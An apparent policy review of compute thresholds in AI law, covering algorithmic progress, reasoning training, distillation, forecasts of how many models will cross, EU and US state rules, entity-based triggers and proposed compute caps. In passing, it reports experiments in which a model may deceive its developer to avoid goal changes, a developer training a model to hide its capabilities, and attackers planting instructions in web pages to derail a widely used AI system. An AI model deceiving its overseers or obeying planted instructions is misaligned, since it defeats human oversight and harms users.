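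Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year when their margins of error are included. Its author's best guess is tenfold, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. It also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a standard test of general knowledge. A comparison of OpenAI's models on that test suggests a rate of two- to fivefold a year.

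Even a tenfold annual rate looks suspicious over a long period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so that rate would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient. The two designs are not different enough to explain that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers one explanation, attributing most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. These are the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16.

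If that is right, some of the apparent annual progress came from developers training larger models, and the compute needed for a fixed capability would not keep falling at the same rate. The problem would then be smaller than the table suggests. But the paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and its conclusions about real models depend on extending the results by five orders of magnitude. Better data is another explanation, and Epoch AI thinks it accounts for much of the gain. Some of that data comes from stronger models, a complication discussed below.

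Heim and Koessler also point out that a capability may become less dangerous as it becomes cheaper. Software companies, for example, can use newer models to find and fix weaknesses that an older model could exploit. In their view, the rate of algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. This argument is more convincing for hacking than for biological weapons, where better defences may require vaccines, protective equipment and years of preparation.

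A threshold can still give regulators early warning. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so new capabilities should usually appear first in models well above the thresholds. Regulators could examine these models before other developers learned to reproduce the capabilities with less compute. At the rates in the table, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would fall below the EU's threshold in 10 to 25 months. The US states would have less time because their threshold is higher, at 10^26 operations. A capability that first took 5 × 10^26 operations would fall below it in 7 to 18 months.

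Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds give developers a reason beyond cost to choose methods that save compute, so some models may fall below the threshold.

### Reasoning training

In 2024 Heim and Koessler could treat post-training as a small addition to pre-training. Later that year, OpenAI released o1, which showed that a small addition could make a large difference. It was the first prominent "reasoning model", a model trained largely with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

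In 2025 Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter compared o1 with GPT-4o, the model on which it was probably based. o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, up from 50%. Their best guess was that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. They argue that the scores would hardly have changed if OpenAI had used the same amount of compute for more pre-training. OpenAI has not published the compute figures or confirmed which model it started from. Because o1 also used more compute for each answer, the extra training was not responsible for the whole improvement.

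Both the EU and California count reinforcement learning towards their thresholds, but they give every operation the same weight. A model with 8 × 10^24 operations of pre-training and 8 × 10^23 of reasoning training totals 8.8 × 10^24 and stays below the EU threshold. A model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and no reasoning training crosses it, although the comparison between GPT-4o and o1 suggests that this model would be much worse at science and mathematics than the first.

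The share of compute that goes into reinforcement learning has grown since then, but outsiders have little reliable data. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Epoch also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. That rate could not last, because if reinforcement learning starts at 10% of pre-training compute, one tenfold increase makes the two equal and a second makes reinforcement learning ten times larger. After that, it can grow only as fast as the developer's whole compute budget.

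Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that the coding-software company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. Composer is a specialised coding model, so the ratio may not hold for general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says only that reinforcement learning has become more important relative to pre-training. The published figures for reinforcement learning compute range from under a tenth of pre-training compute to more than all of it, and none is for a leading general-purpose model of 2026.

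Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this. They cited research in which post-training improved models as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to leave a margin. They also expected that post-training would not let a model skip several generations of scaling. o1's results on science and mathematics tests suggest that they underestimated post-training. But reasoning training works well only on a strong base model, which still takes a great deal of pre-training to build.

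The count may also regain some of its value as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. A developer that uses as much for this as for pre-training doubles its total and is more likely to cross the threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently, so further gains would need a lot of it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data are limited and that developers have probably made reinforcement learning much more efficient since o1. Compute thresholds will catch more reasoning models if Ord is right than if Epoch is.

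### Compute that belongs to another model

Distillation creates a different problem, because much of the compute behind the finished model went into training its "teacher". According to Epoch AI and its co-authors, DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took only 3% as much compute to train. Distillation is now routine at large companies. Meta, for example, used a much larger model called Behemoth to help train the small and medium-sized versions of Llama 4.

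The EU's count includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data but not the compute used to train the teacher model, and New York's legislators removed distilled models from the final version of their law. The compute used to generate synthetic data varies. Generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, which Epoch considers an extreme case. The teacher was GPT-4o, which belongs to a different company.

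Some other uses of compute are harder to assign to any one model. In reinforcement learning, a separate reward model often scores the answers, and its quality limits what the main model can learn. OpenAI researchers partly credited their reward models for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The EU does not count the compute used to train models of this kind. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had models write whole practice environments for its Kimi K2 model, including tasks, tools and marking schemes. Developers also run many experiments before they settle on a final design. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that the final run makes up less than half of companies' spending on research and development compute.

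Counting more of these activities would not necessarily give lawmakers a better measure. Epoch and its co-authors say that researchers don't yet understand how much each activity adds to capability, or how the activities affect one another. Including the teacher's training would also put many small, harmless models above the threshold, because the total for a model distilled from a 10^26-operation model would include all 10^26 operations.

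The better defence of a narrow count is that a strong teacher has to exist first. If training the teacher took enough compute, the law already covers its developer, and regulators can learn what the teacher can do before anyone distils it. This defence is weaker when another company trains the smaller model, perhaps in another country, because that company may have no duties under the law.

### More thinking time and better tools

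A model's abilities also depend on how it is used after training. Users can get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem hundreds of times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU Act and the revoked US order attach no duties to inference compute, the compute a model uses to produce answers. It suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 with enough inference compute. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

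Even heavy use of a model on a single problem takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, uses about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to produce one token. Generating a billion tokens would take 7.4 × 10^19 operations, about 1/45,000 of its training compute. Someone who needs to solve only one dangerous problem could therefore use far more inference compute than is usual and still stay far below a training threshold.

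In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord warns that inference scaling could break the approach of regulating by training compute. But he also notes that the gains from extra thinking time eventually level off, and that raising this limit takes researchers considerable work. A model of GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the normal inference compute. The cost of long answers also discourages large-scale misuse, but perhaps not for long, because the price of reaching a given capability falls quickly, as Epoch stresses in its reply to Ord.

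Ord doubts that lawmakers could solve the problem by adding inference compute to the total. The same model would then be above or below the threshold depending on how a customer ran it, and the developer might not know which.

Tools raise the same difficulty because they can make a model more capable without further training. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a Claude model a much better programmer by giving it access to files, programs and other software. Epoch AI and its co-authors also show that OpenAI's o3 performs substantially better with tools than without them. The company that adds the tools may be different from the one that trained the model.

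For models above a threshold, regulators can deal with much of this through the tests that follow. Heim and Koessler say that evaluators should use fine-tuning and other enhancements to draw out a model's full abilities. A good evaluation would also give the model tools and plenty of time. Models below the threshold may not get such an evaluation. Ansari similarly would keep training thresholds as a pre-screen and add separate rules for how people deploy and use models.

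### Is the link too unstable for law?

Most of the critics discussed so far think the count leaves something out. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that even a better count would not be enough, because the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed number in law. At the time, Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, an AI company that such laws could one day cover. Cohere turned her essay into a policy paper, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

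Hooker points to small models that overtook large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores for models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily beat the older Falcon model, which has 180 billion parameters.

That comparison looks less dramatic when measured in compute. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, training took about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and about 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used nearly a fifth of its compute. Llama was also a newer model, so the comparison is mainly evidence of algorithmic progress, and it doesn't show that more compute had stopped helping developers who used the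 latest methods.

Hooker's stronger argument is that researchers have a poor record of forecasting which abilities will appear at a given scale, even though scaling laws forecast a model's loss well. They therefore have no scientific basis for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number, and the governments that adopted those figures did not provide one. Some known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of private training data, already increase with model size far below either threshold. Two models can also have the same training compute even if only one has had safety training.

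The Biden order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM used about six times that much compute, but Hooker saw no sign that it was clearly riskier than earlier models. A model with biological abilities could also escape the lower threshold if biological sequence data made up less than half of its training data. Heim and Koessler were unsure about this threshold because researchers had done little work on scaling laws for biological models.

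Cohere argues that compute thresholds have less evidence behind them than thresholds in medicine and aviation. Doctors have data on how a baby's risks increase at low birth weights, but nobody has similar data linking training compute to catastrophic harm. The criticism is fair, although any early warning for an unprecedented harm would have the same weakness.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay pays too little attention to what thresholds are for. If crossing the threshold only leads to an examination, lawmakers need a reasonable expectation that new and dangerous abilities will tend to appear first in the largest models, but they don't need to know which abilities appear at 10^26 operations. The difficulty of predicting abilities is then a reason to test those models early. Hooker's argument is stronger against a law that used compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs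 or whether a developer could build it.

Hooker's objection to fixed thresholds is harder to answer, because a threshold that worked well in 2023 can miss important models by 2026 even if its designers understood its purpose perfectly. She would adjust the threshold to each year's models and combine compute with other measures. Heim and Koessler agree that regulators will have to update the threshold.

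### DeepSeek-V3 below both lines

DeepSeek published enough information about its V3 model for anyone to check the count. It is an open-weight model, meaning that people can download its parameters and run it on their own computers. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

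The hardware figures are consistent with this. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800 chip, which can perform nearly 10^15 operations per second in the usual 16-bit format. At full speed, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, so the estimate implies a utilisation of about 35%. Utilisation is about half that if measured against the faster 8-bit format, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for such runs.

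V3 therefore used a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a thirtieth of the threshold in the US state laws. Generating private synthetic data is unlikely to have pushed the total to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, because DeepSeek would have had to generate about 90 trillion tokens with a model of V3's size, six times as many as it used for pre-training.

DeepSeek reported that V3 scored 59% on GPQA Diamond, compared with the 48% that Epoch gives for GPT-4o. In January 2025, DeepSeek applied reasoning training to V3's base model to make R1-Zero. During that training, the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 10% to 71%. Epoch estimates that reinforcement learning added a fifth to the compute, which brought the total to only about 4 × 10^24 operations.

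A later version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, came out in September 2025. Epoch estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index that the MIRI study used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released as its leading model seven months earlier, scored 49.9.

These scores show that a model can match or beat recent leading models in science, mathematics and other general skills while staying well below both thresholds. In their 2024 paper, Heim and Koessler classed models between 10^24 and 10^25 operations as "below the frontier", and considered a threshold low enough to include them a very cautious choice. V3 appeared in that range five months later. The scores do not show that any of the DeepSeek models could help someone build a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack.

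DeepSeek was still following OpenAI, which had released o1 before R1-Zero. The first models to reach a new level of capability have generally been closed models from the largest developers. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Not every open-weight model is below the thresholds, so this lag does not directly measure how soon models below them gain the same capabilities. But it does limit how long regulators can rely on a few companies to control access to a new capability. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a regulator can order it to stop distributing them but cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

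## What else could decide who is regulated, and how can the line be kept current?

A fixed threshold misses some capable models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and it can also cover too many. Because chips get cheaper and companies spend more on training, more models pass 10^25 and 10^26 operations every year, including many that are well behind the frontier when they come out. Regulators then have to spread their staff over more models, and smaller companies take on duties that lawmakers wrote for the largest ones.

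### Forecasts of how many models will cross

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will have passed each threshold by the end of each year through 2028. They start with the world's total AI compute. Its estimated annual growth was 6.3-fold based on historical data and 3.4-fold based on a separate analysis of chip supply. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced a combined estimate of about 4.1-fold a year.

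Next they assume that training released models takes 40% of this compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the two years after that. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users. They divide the training share among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of the compute, and models in the next tenfold band took about 9%. The size of the largest run is hard to predict, because in most years it has taken anywhere from a tenth to almost half of the total. Kumar and Manning therefore ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values:

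| By the end of | Models above 10^25: median (90% range) | Models above 10^26: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These totals are cumulative. In the median forecast, 22 new models pass 10^25 in 2025 and 48 do so in 2028.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell within its 90% ranges. This supports the method less than a test on data from other years would, because they had set its main values using data from the same years. The totals also differ from the number of models the law covers. For example, they include models offered only in China and leave out companies that take on duties by modifying someone else's model.

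Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecast on spending instead. It estimates each year's largest training run from the cost of the hardware, the computation a dollar buys and the length of the run, then assumes that other models will be distributed below it as they have been in the past. The median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, 80 a year later and more than 200 by 2030. The forecast for the start of 2027 ranges from about 10 if investment stalls to about 80 if it booms. The median is close to Kumar and Manning's 24 for the end of 2026, but much higher than theirs a year later. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement for 2026 is not independent confirmation.

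### What the counts show so far

The fullest public count is also Epoch AI's, and its entries stop in mid-2025. By then Epoch had identified 33 models that had probably taken at least 10^25 operations to train, plus 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. That is consistent with the forecast of 45 by the end of 2025, but it is little help in judging the forecast for 2026. Later counts may not be comparable, because one way for a model to qualify as notable is through citations, and Epoch has raised the number required from 1,000 to 5,000.

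Most of the 33 entries are rough estimates, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. Epoch rates only nine as high-precision. It estimated many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use when answering.

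Only two models on the list are above 10^26. Epoch puts xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 and rates that estimate as high-precision. Its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and the range it considers probable (5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) extends well below 10^26.

In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch also estimated that compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, which would have put the largest run at roughly 2.5 × 10^27 by then. Growth may have slowed, or developers may no longer disclose enough for outsiders to estimate their largest runs. Epoch had already noticed in 2025 that frontier developers were publishing fewer details. The leading models of 2026 have probably passed 10^26, but nobody outside the companies can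 list them with confidence.

Official figures could replace some of this guesswork. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list would draw on developers' notifications, but only for models that fall under EU law.

The 33 models on Epoch's list came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models. A regulator that supervised companies instead of models would have had 12 to oversee in mid-2025.

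### Changing the number

The EU's lawmakers expected the 10^25 threshold to become outdated. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission does so by "delegated act", a form of secondary law that it writes after consulting experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, or six if either extends the period. If neither objects, the new figure becomes law. The Article sets no deadline for a review and does not specify whether the figure should go up or down.

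Pressure to use this power began before the duties took effect. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In October, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, published six reports on general-purpose models. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), they covered the compute threshold, how to categorize models, how to use safety benchmarks to judge systemic risk, and a model's reach as a criterion.

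The European Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026 but lowered the priority of the wider criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note from February reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The text of the AI Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave the threshold as 10^25 in September 2026, a month after enforcement began.

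California gives its agencies less power. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend changes, starting by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can change the figures in those definitions. South Korea's government can move faster, because it sets the threshold by decree.

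Even with a faster procedure, regulators would have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. The growing number of models is a reason to raise it, as France and Germany want, but the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, which is a reason to lower it. No change to the threshold can solve both problems. Raising it would leave regulators with fewer models to examine, but more models like DeepSeek-V3 would fall below it, and lowering it would have the opposite effects.

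### Thresholds that move by themselves

Kumar and Manning also studied a threshold tied to the largest training run so far. Every three months, for example, a regulator could look up the largest existing model and cover any new one that used at least a tenth as much compute. If the record were 5 × 10^26 operations, the line for the next three months would be 5 × 10^25. In their forecast, this rule covers a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% ranges from 6 to 35. Raising the line to about a third of the record would cover 6 to 8. A rule could also use rank. Epoch AI's database defines a "frontier model" as one that was among the top ten by training compute when it came out.

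Such a rule would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady, but only because models would leave the law's scope as others overtook them. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone make a biological weapon. Once a competitor has trained a model with 10^28 operations, a new model trained with 10^26 would be exempt, though just as dangerous. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the distance to the frontier.

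A single very large run could also release every other developer from its duties. The regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which in 2026 it could learn only from the company that did the run.

Setting the threshold in dollars has a similar effect. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, eventually covered only models that met two conditions: 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. At the prices Jack Clark used that year, chip rental alone reached $100 million at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If computation has kept getting cheaper at its earlier pace, the same sum pays for more than 3 × 10^26 operations by late 2026. The dollar condition would therefore have raised the effective threshold every year without legislative action. It would also have exempted developers who found a cheaper way to achieve the same capability.

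### Capabilities, users and uses

Lawmakers could instead replace training compute with another trigger. The same questions apply to each candidate:

| Trigger | Is it known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | How could a company manipulate it? | Whom does it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | No | Only with access to the model and the skill to test it | Test less, or train the model to hide what it can do | Developers of poorly tested models |
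| Number of users | No | Yes for an online service, hardly for downloaded models | Delay or divide a release | Developers of unreleased models, or of dangerous models with few users |
| Company revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes | Split the company | Well-funded laboratories with little to sell |
| Research spending | Mostly, from accounts and budgets | Yes, with an auditor | Split the company or relabel costs | Small firms with cheap, dangerous models |

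Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that testing for this directly would be a poor way to decide whom a law covers. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. For example, some experiments suggest that a model may deceive its developer to avoid having its goals changed, but researchers dispute whether models would do this outside the laboratory. Dangerous properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect.

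Ball and Ramakrishnan's most important objection is that if a developer's duties begin when it finds a dangerous capability, it has a reason not to look for one. That would be particularly harmful now, because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about the risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still cautiously consider an additional trigger for a developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous capability. The incentive not to look would be weaker if the developer already had a duty to test.

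The number of users measures how far a failure would spread, which neither compute nor capability does. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an AI system that hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on. An attacker who hid malicious instructions in web pages could make the system malfunction in many places at once, even if the model had no exceptional abilities. Under the AI Act, the Commission already considers reach when deciding whether to designate a model, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. But a model has no users before its developer releases it, and the number of users doesn't measure the harm a terrorist group could do with a single copy.

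Another approach is to regulate how AI is used, regardless of who built it. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, to show the difficulties. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that materially affected decisions about a consumer's access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar services. They argue that the bill defined these decisions so broadly that a firm might have needed an assessment before advertising a vacancy on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Rules on use can work well against discrimination in hiring, but for the risks that concern safety campaigners they put the duty on the wrong party, because a customer can't find or repair a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

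### Regulating the company instead of the model

Policy analyst Ball, who joined the White House science office soon after writing the paper, and legal scholar Ramakrishnan propose an entity-based trigger. It would cover a company because of its size or activities, regardless of any one model's properties. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier. Anthropic has also proposed an entity-based trigger, using revenue and spending.

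Part of their case is that training compute is becoming harder to define. They accept that a law may use a rough proxy, but a compute threshold forces lawmakers to settle technical questions in advance:

- A training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy. Does the repeated work count twice? If the developer tries a new technique and it adds nothing, does that compute count?
- A model keeps learning while customers use it. If all of its computation then counts as training, a popular model could pass almost any threshold. If only some of it counts, the law has to say where training ends.
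- A developer uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, and then trains a second model that stays below the threshold. Should the law treat the second model as covered? Would it matter if human researchers contributed half the ideas, or if the second model went on to design a third?

Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer each of these questions, but that states would answer them differently. The EU and California already differ on synthetic data, another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples. Companies could exploit the differences to stay just below a threshold, and regulators would then have to audit training methods, which wouldn't make anyone safer.

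The other part of their case would hold even if everyone agreed on how to count. Some risks come from a developer's conduct rather than from a model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to screen an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that is supposed to prevent both. Other risks come from combining models. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is far below any threshold. A highly capable agent without knowledge of biological weapons might be safe until the same company connects it to a weaker model that has that knowledge.

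They compare frontier AI with banking and contrast it with medicine. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so US law mostly regulates drugs one at a time. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so much of financial regulation applies to the bank as a whole. AI developers change their models constantly, and a fault in one system can spread to others, for instance when a company uses a flawed model to train or monitor the next one.

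Regulating the company would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. A law that requires a report with every new model has to specify whether a fine-tuned version or a new set of tools qualifies. An entity-based law could instead require the company to report any major new capabilities at regular intervals, and to report separately before any decision likely to create a serious risk, whatever the company called it. The choice of trigger doesn't determine how strict the rules are. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from basic disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power stations face, but do not choose a level within it.

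### Evasion, and the small firm with a dangerous model

A company could try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic in banking, bankruptcy and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. An attempt would also be easy to spot because there are so few firms at the frontier.

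Ball and Ramakrishnan say less about two other weaknesses. Their definition covers work meant to produce models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which is no easier to apply than a count of operations. An auditor would also have to decide which salaries, chips and failed experiments belong to that work. A fixed sum also becomes outdated. Epoch's median scenario assumes that the hardware cost of the largest training run triples each year and reaches $200 billion in 2030. On that trend, a $1 billion threshold would soon no longer single out frontier developers, though it would still exclude most small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect lawmakers to adjust the sum, but less often than they would adjust a compute threshold.

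A more serious objection is that spending is a poor measure of danger if dangerous capabilities become cheap. Clark estimates that a run of 10^26 operations cost $104 million in 2024, including failures. A company could have paid for nine such runs in a year and stayed below $1 billion if it spent little on anything else. A small firm that distilled a stronger model or used a more efficient method would be even further below that line.

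Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that an entity-based law might no longer be adequate if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They would still want one, because the largest developers would probably encounter new dangers first and society would need to learn about them. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They put more weight on making critical infrastructure resilient than on strictly controlling who may possess or use powerful models, because such controls would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation.

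The entity-based trigger therefore misses much the same cases as a high compute threshold. Its advantage is that it can require more of large developers, including rules for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Why the states use compute and revenue together

California, New York and Illinois use training compute to identify frontier developers and a $500 million revenue threshold to decide which of them have the heaviest duties. They use both because revenue alone would cover supermarket chains and oil companies, and compute alone would put the same duties on a start-up as on Google once a run of 10^26 operations became affordable.

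Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a related hybrid, in which a company comes under the law by training one very large model, and its duties then cover its conduct as a whole. They see this as a possible step towards a fully entity-based law. California partly took this approach in SB 53, two months after their paper appeared. The law's rules on whistleblowers and internal governance concern the company's conduct, but the safety framework it requires applies to the company's frontier models, so a swarm of small models can still fall outside that framework.

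The revenue line is also based on the previous year's revenue. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product could train the most capable model in the world and still avoid the heaviest duties. A company that earned $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

The heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue conditions, so the revenue line can only narrow their reach. A rich company whose efficient models all stay below 10^26 is still exempt from them. A law could cover that company by applying to developers that exceed either a compute line or a research-spending line. The second line would have to be research spending because a revenue line would also cover supermarkets. Both lines would still miss a small firm that trained a dangerous model with little compute.

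## Could a legal limit on training compute stop dangerous systems from being built?

A legal cap on training compute could probably stop the largest training runs in countries that enforced it, because those runs need data centres that are hard to hide. A cap alone would not prevent dangerous systems for long, because developers need less compute every year to reach the same capability. The campaigners who have drafted detailed caps accept this, so they also propose registers of chips, inspectors in data centres and, in one draft, a ban on much research into better algorithms.

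### The proposed caps

These campaigners mainly want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at all mental tasks. They fear that nobody could control it and that it could cause human extinction.

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty under which signatories would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24, for example by requiring outside audits. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so, read literally, it would have forced OpenAI to switch off GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

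*Taking control* (2023) set out a route to such a treaty. The United States and the United Kingdom would adopt national caps first, and most of the major AI powers would sign the treaty within a year of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. No such treaty had been signed by November 2024.

Four researchers at MIRI wrote the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Companies could keep running existing models, but nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to train one further. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this limit even for open-weight models that people have already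 downloaded.

These limits are far below the compute used to train frontier models. Under them, OpenAI would have needed approval to train GPT-3, and DeepSeek could not have trained V3. The reasoning training that produced R1-Zero, which Epoch estimates took more than 6 × 10^23 operations, would also have been illegal. A training run at the cap costs around a million dollars.

In a post explaining its figures, MIRI says nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or even a model that could do AI research by itself. Scaling laws can't settle the question because they hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI acknowledges it is gambling that 10^24 operations will be too few to train either with the methods available when the agreement takes effect. It prefers a low limit because a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists.

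Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would allow much larger models. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which he later revised, he proposes an international agency that sets the limit and lowers it as algorithms improve. In one example, he caps training at 10^27 operations and running a model at 10^20 operations per second, which would still allow a training run the size of Grok 4's. Aguirre counts distillation more strictly than the EU does, because he adds the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total.

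ControlAI, a campaign group whose plan is called *A Narrow Path*, puts less weight on a single compute threshold. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour explain that the group would prohibit superintelligence itself everywhere, and regulate and monitor what developers need to build it, including chips and today's most capable models. They oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States because companies could move abroad or get more out of the data centres they already have.

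### Finding the chips

To enforce a cap, governments need to know who has enough chips to break it. Scher and colleagues would require owners to keep any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of these chips, listing their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and would have to update it every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

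New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features, and two or three companies make most of the memory they use. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

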